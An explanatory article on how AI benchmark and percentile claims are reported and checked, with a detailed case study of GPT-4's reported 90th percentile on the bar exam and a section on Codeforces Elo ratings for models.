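# How AI Developers' Benchmark and Percentile Claims Are Reported and Checked

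## What a benchmark percentile says and how one can be checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies nearly always publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a new model. Most of these scores are the percentage of tasks the model got right. Some are percentiles, which rank the model against people who took the same test. The best-known percentile claim dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had reached about the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Percentages and percentiles are easy to confuse. Someone who answers 90% of the questions correctly could be at the 99th percentile on a hard exam and at the 40th on an easy one.

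The developer usually runs the tests, picks which results to publish and explains how it got them. Outsiders can still check a good deal if the developer has disclosed enough.

### Where the scores appear

Developers usually publish scores first in a launch post, a web page for customers and the press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with the release of its flagship model in September 2026, is fairly typical. The headline scores are in the opening paragraphs, followed by praise from customers. Near the bottom are result tables with a total of 40 rows and columns for rival models from Anthropic and Google. Most of the method is in the small print. OpenAI explains there that each score is the highest at any effort setting, and that it tested its models in a research environment or through its programmers' interface (the API), where output can differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

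Some developers also publish a technical report, a longer paper on how they built and tested the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that results from question-and-answer tests mostly lacked error bars, and named the technical report on the Llama 3 models as a notable exception.

A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, and about 40 of those pages cover capability scores. The main results use a standard configuration of maximum effort and default sampling settings, averaged over five trials. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about safety and includes a change log. On September 22, 19 days after publication, OpenAI replaced Astra's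 scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anyone checking a score therefore needs to note which version of the card it came from.

### From answers to a percentile

The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, a large American testing organisation, defines the steps from a test-taker's answers to a percentile. The answers first yield a raw score, which is the number correct or, for essays, the sum of the graders' ratings. Raw scores from two editions of an exam are not comparable, because one edition may be harder. Many testing bodies therefore adjust for difficulty ("equating") and report a scaled score, such as the 400 to 1600 of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The percentile then gives the score's position within a particular group of people, the reference population, and cannot be interpreted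 unless that group is named.

Suppose that 1,000 people sit an accounting exam of 100 questions with a pass mark of 65. Seven hundred fail, 100 score between 65 and 69, and 200 score 70 or more. A model answers 70 questions correctly. It outscores 800 of the 1,000 people who sat the exam, which puts it at the 80th percentile. Among the 300 who passed, it outscores only 100, which puts it at the 33rd. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, but a reader who took the 80th percentile as a comparison with qualified accountants would be badly misled.

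College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* lists two percentiles for every score, one for each comparison group. A total score of 1360 is at the 95th percentile of all American students in 11th and 12th grade (an estimate from a research study) and at the 90th percentile of recent graduates who took the SAT. For total scores, the two percentiles never differ by more than six percentile points, so the choice of group matters much less here than in the accounting example. It is hard to guess how much it matters in a new case without seeing both distributions.

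Conventions for ties also differ. The simplest definition counts the share of the group that scored below the test-taker. College Board counts everyone at or below the score. The most common method, according to ETS, counts everyone below the score plus half of those who tied. If a tenth of the group has a perfect score, a model with a perfect score is at the 90th percentile by the first method, the 100th by the second and the 95th by the third. ETS also warns that going from the 90th to the 95th percentile nearly always takes a larger improvement than going from the 45th to the 55th. Among SAT takers, the first step takes about 80 points and the second about 60.

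The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* gives American test publishers professional guidance on this. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, three professional associations in education and psychology have published it jointly since 1966. The course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote two provisions relevant to percentiles. The first is that the reference population should be clearly described and should be one with which users would ordinarily want to compare their own examinees. The second is that reports should specify who was sampled and how, what share took part, and when they took the test. These provisions address tests for humans, but they would work just as well for a model's percentile.

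### Settings that move the score

The raw score behind a percentile depends on how the developer ran the test, which readers can't tell from the model's name alone.

The harness is the software around the model, which sets its tools, memory and prompts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that may finish a long task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never completes it in a simpler one. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports the size of the effect in *Why benchmarking is hard*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Setup matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness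 setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model computes before it answers, and more computation usually improves its score. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. But on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort, because at higher settings it made small unrequested edits that the grader counted as failures. Trying every setting and publishing the highest score also tends to overstate performance a little, because scores vary by chance and the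 highest is likely to be partly luck.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI gives Astra 88.0% for a single attempt and 99.2% for success within four. The single-attempt figure, often averaged over several runs, is called pass@1. A third option is the majority vote, in which the model answers many times and only its most frequent answer counts. Suppose a model gets a two-option question right 60% of the time, independently on each try. Its chance of scoring is 60% with one attempt, 68% with a majority vote of five, and 99% if one correct answer in five is enough. Voting lowers the chance of scoring when the model is wrong more often than right. If it gets the question right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is correct 32% of the time. Of the three figures, pass@1 is closest to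 what a user gets from asking once.

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model. Developers save many during training and may test one and release another. Anthropic states that its capability scores come from the final version. A released model's name can also cover several variants. OpenAI cautions that the scores it gives for older models, for comparison, may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so an old model's score can differ between two tables even if both are correct.

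Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which lets a model answer from memory. OpenAI extends the term to answers that a model finds online during the test. In ExploitBench, models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI supplemented it with 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the new tasks may be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible under the test's conditions.

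### Chance error

With every setting fixed, a score on a limited number of questions is still only an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. If the model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Astra scored 96.0% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The standard error of that score is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 93.3% to 98.7%.

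The other five models in that row of OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 95.3%, so Astra leads the weakest of them by 3.4 points. For two separately measured scores, Miller combines the standard errors as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which gives 2.3 points here. The gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required to conclude that one model is better. Results for each question, which a table of averages does not include, would allow a more precise comparison, because both models faced the same questions and much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would shrink to 1.7 points and the same gap would just pass the threshold.

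The simple formula assumes that each question is independent and that the model answers it once. Averaging several answers to each question makes the error somewhat smaller. Related questions can make it much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error three times the one the simple formula gives. Small gaps between models are often not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for such calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

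Chance error in a score also affects the percentile calculated from it. The model's score of 70 out of 100 on the accounting exam has a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from 61 to 79, which includes the pass mark of 65.

### Four kinds of check

Outsiders can check a published score in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. A check is stronger when the checker redoes more of the measurement.

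| Check | What the checker does | What the developer must provide | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the citation | Finds the source of the number and compares it with the claim | A source for each score; for a percentile, the reference population | A bad measurement, correctly quoted |
| Recalculating from published data | Works out the score, standard error or percentile again | Raw or scaled score, number of questions, and the population's scores or a pointer to them; ideally the result on each question | Undisclosed settings behind the answers |
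| Re-running the test | Repeats the published test on the same model | Access to the same checkpoint; prompts, harness, effort, attempts and scoring rules | Contamination |
| Testing on a held-out set | Gives the model comparable tasks that the developer has never had | Access to the model, and terms that keep the tasks out of the developer's hands | A badly chosen reference population |

The stronger checks do not replace the weaker ones, because retesting a model does not show who was in the reference population. Checking a percentile therefore always requires one of the first two checks.

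Following a citation takes little time and can show whether two scores are comparable. The Astra launch tables list scores on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, of 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. A reader who follows OpenAI's footnote to Anthropic's system card learns that the Claude score came from a version of the test with three modifications, so the row probably compares results from two versions of BenchCAD. Readers can recalculate a percentile only if someone has published the score distribution. Anyone can use the College Board's table to convert an SAT score into either percentile in seconds, but if an exam has no such table, the reader has to trust the developer's figure.

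Re-runs require much more from the developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, covers safety tests, but its requirements also apply to benchmark re-runs. These are a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult. Agreement between two measurements is reassuring. For example, Anthropic measured 52.3% for its model Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%, a difference well within the standard error of about two points.

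Disagreement between scores is harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the randomness setting, so nobody can trace the cause of a gap. It also found that some companies hosting openly available models return cut-off answers or error messages, which lower a score for reasons that have little to do with the model. Safeguards can also affect a score by passing a question to a different model. Vals AI, an outside testing company, reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that it ran the model with two older Claude models as substitutes for questions the model refused. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 85.02% with the substitutes' help and 79.03% when tasks that needed it counted as failures. Which score to compare with a developer's claim depends on how the developer counted such tasks.

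A held-out set is the only one of the four that directly addresses contamination, and it works only while the tasks stay secret. Sending them to a company's servers risks exposing them. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms.

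## GPT-4 and the 90th percentile on the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score of 298 out of 400 was comfortably a pass, but the percentile is much less certain. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, put the same score at the 68th, 62nd or 45th percentile, depending on the comparison group. He used three of the four kinds of check when he traced the claim to its source, recalculated the percentile and re-ran half of the exam.

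### The exam and OpenAI's claim

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essay questions are worth another 120 points. The remaining 80 come from two longer tasks in which examinees draft documents, such as legal memos, from a supplied file. Martínez treats the essay questions and the longer tasks together as the essay part. Each state sets its own pass mark between 260 and 273, most commonly 270.

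OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 exam results and gives a human percentile for 26 of them. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, but between the 8th and 22nd on Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature, an exam for high school students. On the bar exam, OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile and the previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th. That gain of about 80 percentile points is the largest in the table.

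Martínez found GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam odd, because half of the exam is writing. On the three other writing-heavy exams in OpenAI's table (GRE Writing and two AP English exams), GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 and scored far below the 90th percentile.

OpenAI called its charted percentiles conservative. Where many people share a score, it plotted the low end of the percentile range. For example, 15% of students get the top grade in AP Biology, so GPT-4's top grade appears as the 85th percentile. This is a sensible way to handle ties, but it does not correct for a badly chosen reference population.

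### From the technical report to a footnote

For most of the exams, a reader can find out where the percentile came from. An appendix to the technical report cites score distributions for the SAT, the AP exams, the GRE, a biology olympiad and two mathematics contests. It cites none for the bar exam or for the LSAT, the law school admission test, on which OpenAI reported the 88th percentile. The appendix's only sentence on how the bar exam was run credits collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a research centre at Stanford.

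Those collaborators posted a draft paper at launch, and its final version is *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024). Martínez found that the draft documented very well how they arrived at the score. However, it mentions the percentile only in passing, in a footnote. According to that footnote, which does not name its source chart, GPT-4's combined score would be "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers" on a chart from a recent exam that is generally available online.

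No official chart converts Uniform Bar Exam scores to percentiles. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish one, and the states mostly publish pass rates, since passing is all that matters for a licence. The best-known unofficial substitute comes from Illinois, which published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it switched to the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. Reuters, in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), identified the February 2019 Illinois exam as the benchmark the researchers used.

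The headline figure has no citation. Tracing it leads to a footnote in someone else's draft, and from there to a chart for a different exam in one state. The figure could still be right, but it took a reader considerable work to find out what "test takers" referred to.

Two of the four authors who tested GPT-4 on the bar exam worked for Casetext, and LawNext (2023) reported that the company had recently launched a legal assistant powered by GPT-4. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* describes the release of the results as part of the GPT-4 launch event. The testers were outside OpenAI but depended on it for early access, and the two from Casetext had a commercial reason to welcome a good result. However, the team published the model's essay answers and the grade they gave each one, so anyone can regrade the essays.

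### Why February gives 90 and July gives 68

On Illinois's chart for the February 2019 exam, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, so 298 is at about the 89th. On the state's chart for the July 2018 exam, 290 is at the 59th percentile and 300 is at the 70th, so 298 is at about the 68th.

The February and July bar exams draw quite different groups of test takers. Many of those who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois, the February 2021 exam had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. Repeat takers do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. February's first-time takers may also be a weaker group than July's, since their pass rate was below the 68% for all July takers, including repeat takers. The median score in the Illinois charts is about 264 for February and 282 for July. GPT-4's score of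 298 is about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median.

The 90th percentile therefore fairly describes how GPT-4 compares with people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. OpenAI wrote only "test takers", which most readers would take to mean test takers in general. Forbes went further in a headline that Martínez cites, claiming that GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar.

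July examinees are not an ideal comparison group either, because about 23% of them nationally are repeat takers, who score 16 points below first-timers on the multiple-choice part. Martínez therefore also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers, and among first-time takers who passed. He said first-timers seem the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, in which case it should be calculated among those who pass. He made these remarks at a course for lawyers, which Live Science covered in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

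| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois chart) | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers (Illinois chart) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The choice of comparison group matters most for the essays, where it moves GPT-4 from well above average to near the bottom. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice part and 140 on the essays. The average first-time test-taker scores about 144 on each, so a very good multiple-choice score made up for slightly below-average essays.

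### Recalculating the percentile

The two Illinois percentiles come directly from a chart. No such chart exists for first-timers, so Martínez had to estimate the distribution of their scores. He assumed that it is normal (a bell curve), and therefore completely described by its mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean.

The examiners publish the mean multiple-choice score of first-time test takers, 143.8. They also scale the essay scores so that the two parts have about the same mean and spread. Martínez therefore used 143.8 for the essays too, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

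Nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' total scores, so he worked backwards from a pass rate. In a normal distribution, the share of people below the pass mark determines how many standard deviations the pass mark lies from the mean. This number is called *z*. If *x* is the pass mark and *μ* the mean, the standard deviation is

*σ* = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

Martínez took the pass mark and the first-timers' pass rate from New York, the state with the most examinees. A standard deviation of about 35 points reproduces the percentiles in his tables. With that figure, GPT-4's distance above the mean is

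(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, which is the 62nd percentile among first-timers.

For the comparison with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270. That score is 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, and about 31% of first-timers fall short of it. GPT-4 still outscores all of them, but they no longer count. What remains is the share of first-timers between 270 and 298, divided by the share at 270 or above:

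(0.617 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) ≈ 0.45

This is the 45th percentile, the figure Martínez gives in his results table and the text beside it. The calculation supports that figure, but the abstract and discussion of his paper incorrectly give the 48th for the same comparison. He may have taken the 48th from a later table, which lists it for a score of 300.

The standard deviation is the weakest input, because Martínez combined a national mean with one state's pass rate, but changing it makes little difference. With a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile among first-timers and the 49th among those who passed. With 40, it would be at the 60th and 41st. For a score of 298 to be at the 90th percentile among first-timers, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points, which is impossible when nearly a third of first-timers score more than 17 points below the mean.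 With a realistic standard deviation, the 90th percentile requires a score of about 332.

The July chart is also an independent check on the estimate because it records real scores and doesn't rely on a bell curve. Suppose that 23% of July examinees are repeat takers who trail first-timers by 16 points on each half of the exam, and that both groups' scores have the same spread. GPT-4 would then outscore about 89% of the repeat takers and 62% of the first-timers, or 68% of the whole group. The Illinois chart gives the same figure. The exact match is partly luck because the inputs are rough, but the two methods clearly agree.

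The estimates for the separate parts are less reliable. Martínez had no spread of scores for first-time takers on either part, so he used the spread for all July examinees on the multiple-choice questions. To estimate the percentile among those who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 135 on the part in question, which assumes that nobody can fall below 135 on one part and still pass the exam. He concedes that this is implausible but expects the errors on the two parts to balance out. The 15th percentile for the essays is probably a little too low, because his method leaves out people who passed with weak essays and strong multiple-choice scores, and GPT-4 would have outscored many of them on the essays.

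### Re-running the multiple-choice part

Martínez also checked the score of 298 on which GPT-4's percentile was based. Like Katz and colleagues, he bought official multiple-choice questions from an authorised reseller, and he followed their protocol. They had run each combination of two prompts and three randomness settings three times, for 18 trials. He added two more settings and ran each combination five times, for 50 trials.

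GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly in his trials and 75.7% in theirs. Neither the randomness setting nor the choice between the two prompts had a significant effect. Katz and colleagues had tested a pre-release version of the model, so the agreement also suggests that the version OpenAI sold was about as good at these questions. Martínez converted the result to a scaled score of 158. (The final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* has 157, for a total of 297. The missing point lowers the estimates by one or two percentile points.)

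His confidence interval for the average, 74.7% to 76.4%, is very narrow because it rests on 10,000 answers. But those are 50 sets of answers to the same 200 questions, so the interval doesn't account for how the score might vary with different questions. By the simple formula for the standard error, a score of 75.7% on 200 questions has a 95% interval of about six percentage points either way, or roughly ten scaled points. The total could then be anywhere from 288 to 308, and the percentile among first-timers anywhere from the 50th to the 72nd.

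Martínez then tried prompts that Katz and colleagues had not. The minimal prompt only asked GPT-4 to answer the question. The elaborate prompt used the best settings from the re-run and put several sample questions, with answers and explanations, before the real one. He ran each prompt five times. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the minimal prompt and 79.5% with the elaborate one, or about 150 and 164 scaled points. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this part of the exam. If the essay score stays at 140, GPT-4's percentile on the whole exam among first-time test-takers rises from the 53rd to the 68th.

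The effect of prompting on GPT-4's bar exam score weakens the arguments of OpenAI's critics as well as OpenAI's own. The published score came from fairly plain prompts, and someone who wanted to show GPT-4 at its best could have reported a higher one.

Whether GPT-4's training data contained the exam questions is harder to settle. OpenAI took three random 50-character snippets from each question and searched the training data for them. It found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions and none of the bar exam questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that one must assume GPT-4 was trained on all earlier bar exam questions, and that OpenAI did not document whether it checked. The second claim is wrong, because OpenAI's contamination table has a row for the bar exam. But OpenAI concedes that its method can miss a question if the wording differs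 slightly, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot verify the result. Martínez's re-run doesn't resolve the question, because he also used published questions.

### Grading the essays

Martínez did not regrade the essays. He compared the grading method with the one that the examiners prescribe and found three faults.

Official graders use a detailed guide to each question that lists the issues an answer should raise and explains how to score it. Katz and colleagues did not report using one. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes from real examinees. Maryland describes these as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. It doesn't publish their scores, so judging a GPT-4 essay to be about as good as one of them doesn't establish the essay's score.

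The graders also lacked the standardised training that bar examiners require graders to complete before they start. They were two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer. Nobody disputes their legal knowledge, but applying a particular exam's scale consistently is a separate skill.

The two authors who first graded GPT-4's essays knew that it had written them. Official graders don't know whose work they are reading, and they practise on a shared set of 30 essays until they agree on what each score means. The two authors also sent samples to other lawyers without saying where they came from. Those lawyers gave equal or higher scores, but presumably they also had no rubric or practice set.

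Katz and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they could not replicate the official process, that they debated every score and tried to be conservative, and that readers should look at the answers and decide for themselves. They also changed the task slightly by giving GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately, lightly reworded as a full sentence, because it gave more detailed answers that way. Human examinees have to divide up their answers without this help.

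The published numbers suggest another problem with how grades were converted to points. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both kinds of writing task, which is 70%, and its essay score of 140 is 70% of the available 200 points. ChatGPT's scores follow the same pattern, so the grades appear to have been converted proportionally. In a real exam, the points depend on how other test takers did, because examiners scale the essay scores to match the multiple-choice scores. A 4.2 would be worth more than 140 in a year of weak essays and less in a year of strong ones, so the reported score could be too low or too high.

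Small changes in the essay score have large effects on the essay percentile. Martínez calculates that a score nine points lower would put GPT-4's writing at the 24th percentile among first-time test takers, down from the 42nd, and below the 5th among those who passed. The percentile for the whole exam would fall less, from the 62nd to about the 52nd.

Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed. With 158 points from the multiple-choice part, it needed only 112 from the essays to reach a passing score of 270, and according to his table, about 96% of first-time test takers score higher than that on the essays. A slight error in grading the essays would make the percentile unreliable, but only a very large one would turn the pass into a fail.

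### The reply from the original researchers

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters at the end of May 2023 that they stood by their conclusions, including the 90th percentile. They called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts had set back law students' learning. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

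Neither reason has much to do with the objection. The July 2018 exam also took place before the pandemic, so adjusting for Covid would raise both the July and February figures and leave most of the gap between them. Generous essay grades could have raised GPT-4's score, but not nearly to the 332 points that correspond to the 90th percentile among first-time test takers. GPT-4 would have needed about 174 on the essays to reach that total. At the authors' apparent conversion rate, that is an average grade of 5.2 out of 6, a full point more than they gave it.

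Martínez agreed with Katz and Bommarito that converting the score into a percentile is difficult because the examiners don't publish the distribution of scores.

Katz and Bommarito also promised that the final version of their paper would correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the public discussion. In the main text of that version, they give no percentile for GPT-4's total score. They compare that score with pass marks, and GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice part (the MBE), 75.7%, with the human average of 68%. They mention a percentile only when they remark that GPT-4's "high MBE percentile" gave it plenty of room to pass with weaker essays, which is true for any of the reference populations in Martínez's table. They list his preprint in their references but do not answer his argument about February and July in the main text.

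### How long the check took

Martínez dated his manuscript May 8, 2023, and his preprint went online on May 18, about nine weeks after GPT-4's launch. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* accepted the paper on January 30, 2024 and published it on March 30. The final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* had appeared online on February 26. The peer-reviewed correction came a year after OpenAI's announcement, although readers of the preprint could have known the main result within about two months.

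The original figure spread within a day or so and changed along the way. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the footnote's cautious wording but moved it into the headline. Katz's two universities issued nearly identical announcements with different numbers. Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* has him reporting a result "in the 90th percentile", while Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper* gives the top 15%. Both attach the ranking to GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 75%, whereas the footnote was about the whole exam.

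Even Andreas Oranje (2023), who manages the bar examiners' testing programmes, misreported the result. He wrote in the summer 2023 issue of their magazine that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the multiple-choice part. The article mentions Martínez's challenge only in an endnote.

Martínez's correction was also misreported. He had written that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile of July test takers, but Tech Brew (2024) reported that it was in the 69th. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* adopts his percentiles but says he faulted Katz and colleagues for presenting only GPT-4's best performances. Katz and colleagues state that they averaged the multiple-choice score over all runs.

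### The bar exam as a measure of legal skill

Even if everyone agreed on the 62nd percentile, it would still be unclear how good GPT-4 was at legal work. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (2024), the New York State Bar Association reported on a course for its members about this question, with Martínez as one of the speakers.

He has several doubts about the exam as a proxy, some of which apply to people too. It tests general legal principles rather than the law of a particular state, which practising lawyers have to know. Its multiple-choice questions don't resemble the problems clients bring. And because a licence requires only a pass, examinees have little reason to aim higher. A high percentile on the bar exam therefore partly reflects other people's decision to stop studying once they felt safe, whereas a high percentile on the LSAT reflects competition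 for places at selective law schools.

One doubt specific to AI is that people take the exam from memory, while a model has absorbed so much legal text in training that Martínez compares its situation to an open-book exam. Oranje made a similar point more bluntly, writing that it was surprising that a system able to draw on so much expertise didn't get a perfect score.

Katz and colleagues have a better case on the longer writing tasks than on the rest of the exam. These tasks are set in a fictional state and supply all the law the examinee needs. Some of it may contradict real law, so knowledge from training can mislead the model. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle here and were surprised that it largely kept to the supplied material. Reading an unfamiliar file and drafting a memo from it is also much closer to what junior lawyers do than the rest of the exam is. But this part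 has only two questions and the least reliable grading.

Their results by subject show another problem with using a single score to compare a model with a person. GPT-4 answered 88% of the contracts questions correctly but only 65% of those on torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), below the human average of 71%. On about 15% of the torts questions, it ranked the correct answer last of the four. In the essays, it misapplied the rules on which courts can hear a case and miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust. It also made mistakes with the Rule Against Perpetuities, a difficult rule of property law that many human examinees would have got wrong too.

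The essays are probably the exam's best guide to legal skill, and GPT-4 did worst on them relative to people. Martínez also cites a study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored below average on law school exams. But the evidence for a low ranking in writing has the same weakness as the evidence for a high one, because both rely on 140 points that two authors of the Katz study awarded without a rubric. Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts, recommended that a person check its work, and did not conclude that it could replace a lawyer.

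### Before and after GPT-4

GPT-4's result was a large advance when it appeared. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), published three months before GPT-4's launch, Bommarito and Katz found that GPT-3.5 could not yet pass the multiple-choice part, and they expected a model to do so within 18 months. GPT-3.5 scored 45.1% on the questions that Katz and colleagues later used for GPT-4. Most of that progress remains in Martínez's recalculation, which gives a gain of 60 percentile points instead of 80. He puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile among first-timers, compared with OpenAI's figure of the 10th.

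*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, answered 15 of 20 sample questions correctly, or 75%. That is about the same as GPT-4's score, but with so few questions the standard error is nearly 10 percentage points, too large to show whether the newer model was better or worse. Better prompting had already raised GPT-4's own score to 79.5%.

GPT-4's bar exam score from early 2023 does not show how well current models such as GPT-6 Astra would do on the exam, but the old percentile still circulates. In June 2026, the *Uniform Bar Exam* page of the leaderboard site LLM Stats ranked GPT-4 first, with no other models listed, and gave its score as 0.900. The site had entered the percentile as if it were the exam score, which was 298 out of 400, or 0.745 of the available points.

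## Contest ratings, percentiles and medals in programming and mathematics

GPT-4's bar exam score held up fairly well, and most of the problems came from converting it to a percentile. In programming contests, the difficulty is mostly in establishing the rating itself. Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, keeps a leaderboard of its active users, so it is easy to look up what share of them fall below a given rating. But a model has no rating until someone simulates its performance in past contests, and different ways of doing this give results hundreds of points apart.

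### From solved problems to a percentile

In a Codeforces contest, people write programs to solve problems of widely varying difficulty, and the site runs each program against a set of tests. A contestant's place depends mainly on which problems they solve. Speed also helps, and each failed submission before a successful one carries a penalty. Many contests are for a single division. Division 1 is for people with ratings of 1900 or more, Division 2 is for those below roughly that level, and Divisions 3 and 4 are for weaker contestants and beginners.

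A developer can give a model the problems from a past contest, grade its programs and find the place it would have taken in the real standings. The next step uses the Elo formula, which comes from chess. If contestant A has a rating of *a* and contestant B a rating of *b*, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a contestant has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and about a 91% chance of beating one rated 400 points lower. A model's rating is the value at which the formula predicts the place the model took in the contest. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates this rating by adding up every contestant's chance of beating the model and adjusting the model's rating until the total matches its place.

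Suppose 100 people enter a contest, 50 rated 1200, 30 rated 1600 and 20 rated 2000. A model's simulated score puts it 19th, behind 18 of them. If the model were rated 1900, each person rated 2000 would have a 64% chance of beating it, each person rated 1600 a 15% chance and each person rated 1200 about a 2% chance. The expected number of people ahead of it would be 12.8 + 4.5 + 0.9 ≈ 18, which matches its rank, so its rating is about 1900. If a few failed submissions had dropped it to 25th place, its rating would be about 1800.

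The last step is to convert the rating to a percentile among Codeforces users. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) places 1807 at the 93rd percentile and 2092 at the 96th, so 1900 would be at about the 94th. The model beat 82 of the 100 people in its contest. The percentile is higher because it compares the model with Codeforces users in general, who are weaker on average than this contest's entrants.

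As on the SAT, a small percentile gain near the top requires a large improvement. By OpenAI's figures, moving from the 98th percentile to the 99.8th requires 510 more rating points.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opens by placing o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, and an appendix gives its rating, 1673. Customers that day got an early version, o1-preview, instead of o1. It had a rating of 1258 and was at the 62nd percentile, a result the post includes but leaves out of its opening claim.

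OpenAI wrote that its simulated contests closely matched the real rules and allowed ten submissions. It didn't list the contests or explain how it chose which of o1's programs to submit.

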